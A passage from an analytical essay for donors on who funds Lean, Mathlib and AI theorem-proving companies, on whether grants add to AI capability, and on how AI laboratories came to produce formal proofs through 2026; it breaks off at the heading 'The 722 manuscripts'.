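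Another of Axiom's results counts against Bessis. Earlier in 2026, he imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could understand. The actual proof, from Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, was more than eight times as long. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Yet nine days later, Axiom announced that it had used the method Alpöge and Claude developed to prove related theorems about infinitely many other number systems. These proofs assume three published theorems as axioms and await independent review. If they hold up, it is possible to build on a proof of this length before mathematicians have fully understood it.

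### If the laboratories pay

A user has reason to pay for shared infrastructure alone when it expects to gain more than the whole cost. If one of the 20 companies in the earlier example expected to gain $1.5 million from the work on Mathlib, it would spend the $1 million itself and everyone else would benefit. This becomes more likely as companies earn more from formal proof. Axiom already lets anyone use its online tools for checking and repairing Lean proofs for free. A donor should therefore expect *r_s* to rise first for the tools and definitions that a rich company wants.

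Companies might also build libraries and keep them private. Bryan Wang, replying to Buzzard, predicted that each company would end up with its own copy, especially once a big prize seemed within reach. thequantummilkman also thinks companies would be tempted to do this. It would strengthen the donor's case, because only people outside the companies would depend on the public version.

Some infrastructure is valuable because it doesn't belong to a laboratory. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Anthropic could have run the same tools, but people would have had less reason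 to believe the result. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative could vouch for it because they had no stake in Claude's success.

Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities did this checking within a day, but the problem was the most famous in mathematics. Volunteers are unlikely to be as enthusiastic about each of the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October, so such work may still need donations.

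AI may also take over the reviewing. In the Lean FRO's Tau Ceti project, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers judge them against published criteria. Myers had recommended a more modest approach for Mathlib, in which AI handles the more mechanical parts of review. If either works well, reviewers will be less scarce, and a grant that trains or employs more of them will achieve less than it would today. Bessis thought in early 2026 that AI's ability to canonize proofs was barely above zero. Axiom's claims suggest that it has improved since then, but outsiders will need some time to find out how much.

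### Help for the laboratories

A donor who funds shared infrastructure can't stop the laboratories from using it. If nobody else would pay to improve Lean, then both the safety benefit and any capability the laboratories gain from the improvement depend on the grant, so *r_s* and *r_c* are both low. The public-goods argument therefore shows that the grant has an effect, but not that the effect is good.

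The parts of the infrastructure probably differ in how directly they help people build provers. For the six months from September 2026, the Lean FRO plans simple commands that recheck a proof with several independent kernels, and a public registry, Palomar, that records exactly what each verified theorem states. These mainly help people decide what to believe. The FRO also plans to turn lean-beam, through which AI agents interact with Lean, into a finished product, because customers have said that such tools should come with Lean. Better agent tools help outside mathematicians too, but they help anyone building a prover more directly. The Mathlib Initiative's first-year goals likewise included tools for extracting AI training data from the library, alongside faster review.

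The non-profits have also begun to produce proofs with AI. Besides Tau Ceti, the Lean FRO is using AI agents to write verified algebra software, and Backlist's *Formal Frontier* describes a Mathlib Initiative project to make AI autoformalization useful to researchers and keep it open source. Their work will be public, unlike much of what companies produce, but a donor who wanted to leave proving to the companies may still fund some by supporting the non-profits.

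Donors could restrict their grants to reviewers or independent checkers. But if the Lean FRO would have paid for a new checker out of its general budget, a grant for the checker frees that money for agent tools. The restriction changes what the organization does only if the checker would otherwise have gone unfunded.

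## Who pays for Lean, Mathlib and the proving companies

Investors have put more than $650 million into companies that build provers, and a few very rich donors and large companies account for most of the known gifts to the non-profits. One more grant would therefore not make a large difference to formal mathematics as a whole, though it probably would to Mathlib's reviewing, which still more or less depends on small donations.

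The table lists the main commitments. A dash means no figure.

| Kind of money | Date | From | To | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Sept 2021 | Charles Hoskinson | Carnegie Mellon University | $20M | Center for formal mathematics, using Lean |
| Philanthropy | July 2023 | Simons Foundation International, Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin | Lean FRO | – | Founding support |
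| Philanthropy | Dec 2024 | XTX Markets | Project Numina | €3M | Open formal data and provers |
| Philanthropy | Dec 2024 | XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | $9.2M | Launch |
| Philanthropy | July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5M | Making Lean easier to use |
| Philanthropy | July 2025 | Alex Gerko | Mathlib | $5M | Mathlib Initiative |
| Philanthropy | Sept 2025 | XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | raised to $18M | First 29 grants |
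| Philanthropy | Mar 2026 | XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund | $13.5M more | Second round, small grants |
| Philanthropy | Sept 2026 | XTX Markets | Lean FRO | – | Further support |
| Public | Sept 2025 | US National Science Foundation, with the Simons Foundation | Institute at Carnegie Mellon | – | Computer-aided reasoning |
| Public | 2025 | ARIA (UK) | One team building AI provers | eight figures | Cancelled before award |
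| Venture capital | 2024–25 | Investors | Harmonic | $75M, $100M, $120M | Provers; valued at $1.45 billion |
| Venture capital | 2025 | Investors | Axiom | $64M | Seed round |
| Venture capital | Mar 2026 | Menlo Ventures and others | Axiom | $200M | Series A |
| Venture capital | June 2026 | Khosla Ventures | Pramaana Labs | $27M | Verification in Lean |
| Venture capital | by Nov 2026 | Investors | &Truth | $70M | Verification |
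| Venture capital | by Nov 2026 | Jaan Tallinn's fund and others | Sequent | $2.2M | Early funding |
| Company gift | Feb 2026 | Harmonic | Lean FRO | $300,000 | General support |
| Company gift | July 2026 | Amazon | Lean FRO | – | Long-term support |
| Company gift | Oct 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Simons Foundation | Mathematicians, through the Simons Foundation | $15M | Understanding AI results |

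The venture rounds total about $658 million, and the philanthropic gifts of known size total about $65 million. The only known sums that went directly to the Lean FRO or Mathlib are Gerko's $10 million and Harmonic's $300,000. The unknown sums, especially Amazon's, could raise this direct funding a lot, but they would have to total hundreds of millions of dollars to bring the non-profits' funding close to the companies'.

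### A few rich donors

The first large gift in the table went to Carnegie Mellon University from Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Cardano. *Carnegie Mellon Receives $20 Million to Establish Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics* (2021) announced the gift. The university planned to use it to support Lean's library, build tools that turn ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones, and make teaching materials. Hoskinson gave twice as much as Gerko later gave to the Lean FRO and Mathlib together, and he gave it two years before the Lean FRO existed.

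Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) thanks three founding donors and sets a five-year goal of making Lean self-sustaining. After one year, the Lean FRO had hired eleven people and reported that donors had given enough to put Lean on "a strong path towards self-sufficiency". This is hard to reconcile with Miranda's later remark that the organization is "fighting to stay funded". Both could be true if the early money covered only the first few years, but a donor should ask to see the accounts before assuming the Lean FRO is short of money.

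The gift from Gerko, who runs the trading firm XTX Markets, therefore seems to have funded new work at an organization that could already pay for its basic work. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* says that the Lean FRO's half of the money would make Lean easier to use and link formal mathematics more closely with informal mathematics. That half pays for five engineers for three years, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). They are building an online workspace, tools for writing papers that combine prose with Lean code, and educational material.

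If all $5 million goes to that team, each engineer costs about $333,000 a year. At that rate, the Lean FRO's 20 engineers would cost nearly $7 million a year, and a $1 million gift would run the whole organization for about two months. This is only a rough guess at its budget.

The other half of Gerko's gift set up the Mathlib Initiative. Besides paying for reviewers, it was meant to extend the library, partly with definitions useful for programming. According to the announcement, one benefit of better formal systems is that they will provide datasets for future AI tools.

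洪's *英國男Alex Gerko創辦XTX交易公司 去年獲分紅8.95億英鎊* reports that XTX paid Gerko £895 million for 2025, so his $10 million gift was less than 1% of one year's payout. The article also reports that XTX has invested in Anthropic, and a headline on XTX Markets' news page describes the firm as "striking gold" with that investment. Gerko may support Lean for reasons unrelated to Anthropic, since he has a doctorate in mathematics and his firm pays for a great deal of mathematics education. But he has no financial reason to avoid grants that help the AI laboratories, so a safety-minded donor who gives alongside him shouldn't assume that he is trying to avoid them.

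XTX gave €3 million to Project Numina, a French-led non-profit that planned to write up to 100,000 formal problems and proofs and to develop AI provers that anyone could use. Its stated aims included "general progress in AI reasoning". A donor worried about advancing AI capabilities would probably have rejected the proposal, or at least wanted to know how much AI laboratories would gain from the data.

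All the philanthropic money in the table since 2023 comes from Gerko or his firm, XTX, apart from the founding donors' unknown contributions. If XTX had a bad year or Gerko lost interest, a large part of the funding could disappear at once.

### What the AI for Math Fund chose

The AI for Math Fund is the best evidence of how much good work goes unfunded. Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets (2024) offered grants of up to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years. The fund received 280 applications, and XTX doubled its contribution because so many were good, according to the Human Computation Institute, one of the winners. Even then, only 29 teams, about one in ten, received grants, which averaged roughly $620,000.

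According to de Moura, 14 of the 29 projects feature Lean. One of them connects Mathlib to a large database of objects from number theory. Andrew Sutherland, who works on that project, told MIT News that the development of automated theorem provers is "under-resourced". He was a grantee speaking about his own field, but the number of applications supports his claim.

The rest of the money went to varied work. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a project to build AI assistance for Isabelle, a rival of Lean. The Human Computation Institute received $804,540 to combine AI with human intelligence to work on unproved theorems. Connecting a database to Mathlib is shared infrastructure, while working on unproved theorems is much closer to what companies already pay for. A donor who accepts the argument for funding only infrastructure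 would much prefer some of these grants to others, but can't choose among them when giving to the fund as a whole.

In March 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a new round and $3 million was for very small grants and other efforts to build the field. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* requires winners in the new round to make their code, data and results public. It also offers seed grants of up to $100,000, including for datasets to train or evaluate AI systems on mathematics. This openness spreads the benefit widely, but it also lets laboratories download the training data.

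The fund sensibly prefers work that wouldn't otherwise happen, but that preference doesn't show that it chose such work. A better test would be to follow up with the 251 teams that got nothing, especially those that only just missed. If most of them found money elsewhere or did the work anyway, the winners probably would have too. Nobody seems to have published such a follow-up. It would cost very little compared with the grants, and a donor could reasonably make it a condition of contributing.

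### Public money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the institute for computer-aided reasoning that Jeremy Avigad directs at Carnegie Mellon. The Simons Foundation also contributes, according to Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing*. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes one of the institute's early events, held with an older institute in Berkeley in October 2025. Mathematicians spent a week there formalizing the theory of partial differential equations in Lean. Few companies would pay for such an event, because it produces a few more definitions and a group of people who know how to write them.

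DARPA, the American military's research agency, has a program, expMath, that aims to speed up mathematics with AI, and the NSF has one on AI and formal methods. It isn't clear how much either program is spending now or how much of that reaches Lean or Mathlib. These amounts matter to a private donor because a single federal program can easily be larger than everything Gerko has given to Lean and Mathlib.

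Public funding plans can also change quickly. In 2024, Britain's ARIA was about to fund provers, but it later cancelled its grant. A donor who had declined to fund provers because ARIA was going to would have made the right decision for the wrong reason.

### Money from investors

Harmonic has raised $295 million in three rounds, nearly 30 times Gerko's gift. The company depends on Lean and is one of its richest users, but it doesn't need donors to cover its own costs. It therefore shouldn't be counted with Lean among the neglected efforts that philanthropy keeps alive.

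Axiom has raised almost as much. Carina Hong founded it in March 2025, and a year later it raised $200 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Some of this capital has paid for work that would once have needed a foundation's money. Axiom formalized the Stacks Project, and in June 2026 it announced EconLib, a library of economic theory in Lean. Investors presumably hope that these libraries will help Axiom's provers, so the company may stop maintaining them if they are no longer useful to it.

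Newer companies are raising money too. The Lean FRO lists Pramaana Labs, which came out of stealth in June 2026 with $27 million for verification in Lean. Math, Inc. is another, though it isn't clear how much it has raised. These rounds are consistent with Dougherty's guess of nine to ten figures for 2025.

Sequent is the one company in the table where a donor of moderate means could make much difference. It raised $2.2 million, including money from the fund of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gives heavily to AI safety. Even so, it is hard to judge whether other investors would have replaced that money. An early investor with a good reputation can persuade others to join, but a promising company that proves theorems with AI would probably have found $2.2 million elsewhere, given that investors put $200 million into Axiom.

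### What companies give back

Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean "the backbone of our mission". The $300,000 was about 0.1% of what the company had raised, and would pay for one engineer for about eleven months at the cost per engineer of Gerko's team. A gift this small is what one would expect from a company that benefits from a public good and hopes others will pay for most of it. But Harmonic could have given nothing, and the word "inaugural" suggests that more may follow.

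In July 2026 Amazon made the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. Amazon didn't state the sum, but it must be more than $5 million if the Lean FRO counts Gerko's gift as a single donation. Amazon also employs de Moura, the Lean FRO's chief architect, as a scientist in its cloud division.

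Amazon has practical reasons to pay for Lean. It uses Lean to check the policy language that limits what its customers' AI agents may do, the privacy protections in one of its data services, and the software that prepares programs for its AI chips. One of its scientists recently used a language model with Lean to verify how the Aurora database repairs its stored data, much faster than by hand. Byron Cook and Shawn Bice, two Amazon executives, said the company wanted an outside organization to develop Lean because customers, auditors and regulators can inspect the tools for themselves, and because every library that outsiders write makes Amazon's next project easier.

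So at least one company, Amazon, gains enough from Lean to pay a substantial part of its costs. This weakens the claim that only philanthropists will pay for shared infrastructure. The funding also gives Amazon some influence over what the Lean FRO does next, although the organization is legally independent. Cook and Bice credited Lean with a "pivotal role" in the development of AI reasoning.

The frontier laboratories have been less generous to Lean itself. The Lean FRO's published history, which runs to September 2026, records gifts from Harmonic and Amazon but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though the list may be incomplete. Companies can also help in other ways. De Moura names Google DeepMind and Amazon as supporters of CSLib, a shared Lean library for computer science. Anthropic relied on the Lean FRO to vouch for its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but there is no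 record of Anthropic making a gift on the scale of Amazon's.

### The $15 million for mathematicians

On October 15, 2026, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. For the most part, this is not money from the AI laboratories for formal mathematics.

NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that the $15 million will pay for workshops, conferences, lectures and special programs, some of them chosen through an open call for proposals. Mathematicians will use these events to evaluate recent AI results, learn to use the tools, and agree on standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, so the other $5 million presumably comes from the Simons Foundation. Part of Anthropic's share is computing power and access to Claude rather than cash. Both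 companies will also let foundation-supported researchers in mathematics and other sciences use their AI tools.

None of the announced purposes is maintaining Lean or Mathlib. The coverage mentions Lean only as something the Simons Foundation had supported before. Some money could still reach Lean indirectly. The foundation might well fund a workshop on writing definitions for Mathlib, or on checking whether AI-written Lean statements mean what they should, if someone proposed one. But neither access to Claude nor a conference would pay reviewers' salaries or maintain Lean's kernel.

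OpenAI's US$5 million is mainly for understanding mathematics produced by AI. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) connects the funding with the hundreds of papers that OpenAI had released nine days earlier. Even when a result comes with a Lean proof, people still have to work out why the proof succeeds and what else they can do with it. OpenAI is paying outsiders to explain its mathematics, and said that it would keep adding formal versions of the results itself.

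The gift may also have been a response to criticism. Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat*, relaying Euronews, reports that it came after the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of plagiarism over the Navier–Stokes problem and of disrespect for the norms of research. Two mathematicians had said they were close to a similar result, and OpenAI denied having seen their work. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have given the money without the criticism. If OpenAI gave it to protect its reputation, the mathematicians who complained in public may have brought in more money for their field than a donor of ordinary means could.

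### Whether gifts attracted other money

Lean and Mathlib probably attracted venture capital, but most of the credit seems to belong to Microsoft and years of volunteer work rather than to the Lean FRO's founding donors. The Lean FRO opened in July 2023, and Harmonic, which the Lean FRO calls the first startup based on Lean, launched in June 2024. This timing is consistent with early donations having brought in the later millions. But the community finished moving Mathlib to the current version of Lean in the same month that the Lean FRO opened, so Harmonic's founders could have used both even if the Lean FRO had never existed. AI models were also improving quickly, which would have attracted investors to mathematics in any case.

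Tom Kalil of Renaissance Philanthropy says the AI for Math partnership is inspiring people in computer science, physics and quantum science to invest more in formalization. He gives no amounts, and he runs the organization that manages the fund. CSLib's organizers announced it in August 2025, a month before the fund's first awards, so it is weak evidence for his claim. Software companies also have their own reasons to want verified computer science.

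The best-documented case of attracting money is the fund's own first round, in which good applications persuaded XTX to double its contribution by giving about $9 million more. If a safety foundation had quietly paid for the ten best projects before the deadline, XTX would have seen weaker applications and might not have given the extra money. The foundation would then have paid for projects that XTX was willing to fund, and its real contribution would have been whatever XTX did with the money it saved.

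It is hard to predict what XTX would do with money it didn't need for Lean. The firm has committed £26 million to pure mathematics in British universities and $40 million to a fund for talented young mathematicians and scientists. If its charitable budget is separate from its investments, the money would probably go to something similar, which most safety-minded donors would consider harmless or good. If not, a little of it might end up in AI companies.

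In September 2026, two months after Amazon's record donation, XTX announced further support for the Lean FRO. This is some evidence against displacement, because one would expect XTX to have held back if Amazon's money had simply replaced other donors'. But XTX may have decided before it heard about Amazon's donation, and nobody has published the size of either gift. The Lean FRO still lists its founding donors in its acknowledgments, but they may be giving less than they did.

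The more investment a donor expects a gift to attract, the harder it is to argue that the gift adds little to AI capability. Suppose donor-funded improvements to Lean attracted only 1% of the $658 million in venture capital that the proving companies raised. That would be $6.6 million, more than Gerko gave to either non-profit, and investors would want the companies to spend it on making provers more capable.

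### What would have happened without the money

Donors can ignore most of the proving companies. If every foundation had refused to fund AI provers since 2024, Harmonic and Axiom would have raised about as much as they did. A grant for another general-purpose prover probably has a replaceability close to 1, meaning that nearly all of its benefit and harm would happen without it. Exceptions would be a prover for a proof assistant that companies neglect, or one that must be open so that outsiders can study it.

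The effect of the Lean FRO's founding donors is harder to estimate. They paid for Lean's independence as much as for its code. Without them, Amazon might have kept Lean going inside the company, since it employs de Moura and depends on his work. Lean would then probably have grown more slowly in areas outside Amazon's interests, and fewer people would trust a proof because Lean had accepted it.

A new gift to the Lean FRO probably achieves less. Amazon and XTX both have reasons to maintain the kernel and the main tools, so the most important work would go ahead anyway and the gift would pay for lower-priority work. One candidate is a debugger, a tool for tracing errors in programs. The Lean FRO declined to build one in its plans for the six months from September 2026 because this would use up "scarce compiler engineering time". It also thought AI was making debuggers less necessary, so more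 money might not have changed the decision. A donor could ask which projects the organization turned down only for lack of staff, and whether any of them would help people check AI systems.

Grants for smaller research projects fall somewhere between the two. Many teams applied to the AI for Math Fund, but teams apply for money whenever it is offered, so this doesn't show whether they could have found it elsewhere. Without a follow-up of the teams that were turned down, any estimate of replaceability here is a guess, and 0.5 would be as defensible as 0.2 or 0.8.

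Mathlib fits the donor's original picture best. Its reviewing depends on volunteers and on Gerko's $5 million, and no company is recorded as donating to it directly. Amazon's interests are in software, so it has less reason to pay for reviews of definitions in symplectic geometry. Without Gerko's gift, Mathlib's maintainers would have kept working in their spare time, with a longer queue and fewer people to sort it. Faster reviewing may have only a modest safety benefit, but others seem less likely to provide it than to provide anything else in the table.

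Even there, a new donor's impact depends partly on what Gerko does. He could easily afford to renew his gift several times. If he intends to, another $1 million for reviewers may only let him spend less, but if he doesn't, it could keep trained reviewers from leaving when his money runs out. His plans aren't public, but a donor could ask XTX about them.

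## How the laboratories came to write formal proofs

Donors who expect formal funding to add little to AI capability assume that the frontier laboratories will improve informal reasoning anyway, and results since 2022 support that assumption. Some also assume that the laboratories leave formal proving to others, which was never quite right and was plainly wrong by late 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's general models were writing Lean proofs of major results.

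The table lists the main results. "Lean" in the last column means only that the kernel accepted the proof.

| Date | System | Result | Language of the proofs | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI's prover | 41.2% of miniF2F | Lean | Lean |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof | Olympiad problems | Lean | Lean |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's general model | 35 of 42 points at the Olympiad | Prose | Three former medalists engaged by OpenAI |
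| July 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | Five of six Olympiad problems | Prose | The Olympiad's graders |
| Early 2026 | Numina-Lean-Agent | All Putnam 2025 problems | Lean | Lean |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | At least five of ten First Proof problems, by its own estimate | Prose | Outside experts, in part |
| Aug 2026 | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Ten research results | Prose, then Lean | Lean; outside experts read the prose |
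| Sept 2026 | OpenAI's next internal model | Navier–Stokes | Prose and Lean | Lean; a Cambridge team compared the two |
| Oct 2026 | The same model | 722 manuscripts | Prose, with Lean for about 42% of main results | Lean, in part; individual mathematicians |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic's Claude, with Levent Alpöge | Riemann Hypothesis | Lean | Lean; the Lean FRO and Mathlib community |

### Two early provers

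OpenAI was working in Lean before it released ChatGPT. Its paper *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes a language model that searched for Lean proofs of competition problems. Researchers collected formal statements of varying difficulty, without proofs, and at first the model could prove only a few. OpenAI trained it on the proofs it had found, and it then proved harder statements. After eight rounds of proving and training, it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems written in formal languages. The previous best was 29.3%.

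By 2022 OpenAI was funding work on formal mathematics, partly because it resembles games such as chess and Go, in which a program can check automatically whether the player has succeeded. Critics of funding formal mathematics now worry about this same property.

Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with AlphaProof, which learned from competition problems that a model had translated into Lean. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives their number as about a million. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute recalled that Lean had then been the first and only way for AI to do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That remained true for only about a year. If it had lasted, anyone who improved Lean would also have improved the main route to stronger mathematical AI.

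### The Olympiad of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental language model the six problems of that year's Olympiad, under the students' rules. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet access or tools, so it couldn't use Lean. It solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI itself engaged the three former medalists who graded the prose proofs independently of each other. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand.

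Prediction markets had given an AI system less than a 20% chance of winning gold by the end of the year, though on slightly stricter terms. In June, Tao had explained why training a model to write long proofs was hard: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Lean was supposed to solve that problem, because its kernel checks proofs without human graders. OpenAI evidently found another solution but hasn't explained it.

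Two days later, Google announced that its model had also solved five of the six problems in prose. Google said that its approach had been "based purely on natural language", but that it was still developing AlphaProof, the best-known formal prover. Harmonic reached gold-medal level in Lean, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also had a Lean prover.

Members of the Lean forum disagreed about what OpenAI's result meant for them. Asher thought it was a reason to give general models the tools to use Lean rather than train models specially for it. Andy Jiang doubted that the model was really general, pointing out that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by general methods and could still only play Go. Rute observed that recent Lean provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, used general language-model methods almost unchanged. Another member saw AlphaProof's developers in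 Google's acknowledgments and wondered whether Google had used Lean to train the model that checked its prose, but Google revealed too little about its method for anyone to tell.

The laboratories' work on the Olympiad is good evidence that they would have pursued informal reasoning without donors' help. An OpenAI researcher said that the reinforcement learning system used for the Olympiad had also helped train both the commercial product ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. A company trying to improve such products would have built the system even if it had no interest in mathematics.

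### General models with Lean tools

Asher's prediction came true within months. Clark, in *Import AI 442*, describes Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates. Its developers came from eight institutions, most of them universities in China and Britain, and included Project Numina, the non-profit to which XTX gave €3 million. They didn't train a prover. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and gave it four kinds of help:

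- software for reading, running and changing Lean code
- a search engine for existing theorems and definitions
- Google's Gemini models, which wrote informal solutions to work from
- a way to ask other language models for advice when it got stuck

On competition problems, the agent matched proprietary systems with much more machinery built specifically for mathematics, which suggests that these problems no longer require a specialized prover. The evidence is thinner for research. Two experts worked with the agent on and off for less than two weeks to formalize the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a result about integrals. They produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 new definitions, lemmas and theorems by itself. But we don't know how far it would have got without the experts.

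The startups seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Axiom trains its own mathematical models, but its chief executive told Mehta that most other verification startups don't.

Numina-Lean-Agent has two conflicting implications for a donor. Anthropic and Google had already paid to develop the general models it uses, so a grant to train another prover would probably duplicate what a general model can do. But the cheap tools added to those models made a large difference. Clark concludes that simple tools can bring out far more ability in existing models than people expect. A small grant for a theorem search engine might therefore add more to AI's proving ability than its size suggests.

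### Research problems in prose

While others were connecting general models to Lean, OpenAI was trying its models on research problems in prose, where mistakes are easier to miss. In October 2025 one of its managers, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The site marks a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Lean wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because its kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is new.

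A fairer test came in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten problems from their own research whose solutions they hadn't published. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, gave them to a model the company was training to reason more rigorously. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the process was untidy. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, had it expand some proofs after experts commented on them, and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

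Across all the entrants, AI appears to have at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. But the organizers found some of the solutions almost impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much people had helped. For a second round, they ran the tests themselves and recruited human referees. Harvard FAS reports that they also turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models. This independent test therefore doesn't cover the models behind the laboratories' most impressive claims.

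In May 2026, an unreleased general model from OpenAI settled a question Erdős had asked in 1946, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Mathematicians soon built on the disproof, and OpenAI later listed five follow-up papers, which are better evidence of its value than the company's own description. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, called the result exciting but described his company's work as "complementary, but different", because Axiom pairs readable proofs with Lean versions (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026)). So a startup could still present formal proof as what set it apart from OpenAI, though that difference lasted less than three months.

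### Ten results, each with a Lean proof

In August OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains how the company produced them. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, found the arguments, using computation that would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges for its Sol model. Staff wrote them up with Astra's help, and Astra then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI didn't say how much the translation cost.

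Quartz reports that the Lean code is free to reuse and contains no "sorry" placeholders, and concludes that every step is fully verified. This slightly overstates the case, because someone still has to check the axioms and the formal statements.

Outside experts who read the 249-page paper objected to its claims of credit and novelty, which Lean doesn't check. They didn't claim that the proofs were wrong. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the result on packing balls in high dimensions depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI had presented as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that a celebrated result about groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI initially claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, but later corrected this, according to Scientific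 American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

In August, OpenAI didn't need a separate formal prover, because the model that found the arguments also formalized them. This is the important point for a donor. Once a laboratory's general model can do this, the laboratory gets better at formal proving whenever it improves the model, whether or not it cares about formal mathematics.

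### A Lean proof that differs from its paper

On August 28 OpenAI began training another internal model. By September 21 it claimed that this model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours were needed to formalize and verify it. If those figures are right, the formal work took about a fifth as long as the discovery. By contrast, the human team formalizing Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing had spent about two years on a proof that was already known.

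A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports this and Kevin Buzzard's complaint that the laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

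The mismatch matters most to people who want to learn from the proof, because they will read the paper, and the kernel hasn't checked the paper's argument. A million-dollar prize and the field's attention gave OpenAI strong reasons to get this right, but outsiders found the problem.

### What mathematicians asked of the laboratories

OpenAI approached several prominent mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group asked mathematicians how laboratories should release results and received more than 600 replies.

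AGMAI published its recommendations on September 29 in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other people can't use. If a laboratory does it anyway, and nobody there understands the resulting proof, the group wants the laboratory to formalize it "as far as possible". The Lean files should meet the community's standards and, in particular, include a challenge file for comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a separately written statement of the theorem. If formalizing would delay the release too much, the laboratory should say clearly what it has and hasn't formalized. For example, the Lean proof might assume some standard results.

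The group also wants laboratories to publish their prompts and computing costs, and to say how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. It wants them to deposit the results in a repository that no AI laboratory controls, and to pay for the work of understanding the results through existing non-profits that decide how to spend the money.

Mathematicians therefore now expect laboratories to supply formal proofs themselves. If the laboratories comply, a donor has little reason to pay for formal versions of their theorems. The same reasoning does not apply to maintaining formal libraries. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building and maintenance of reusable formal libraries.

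### The 722 manuscripts

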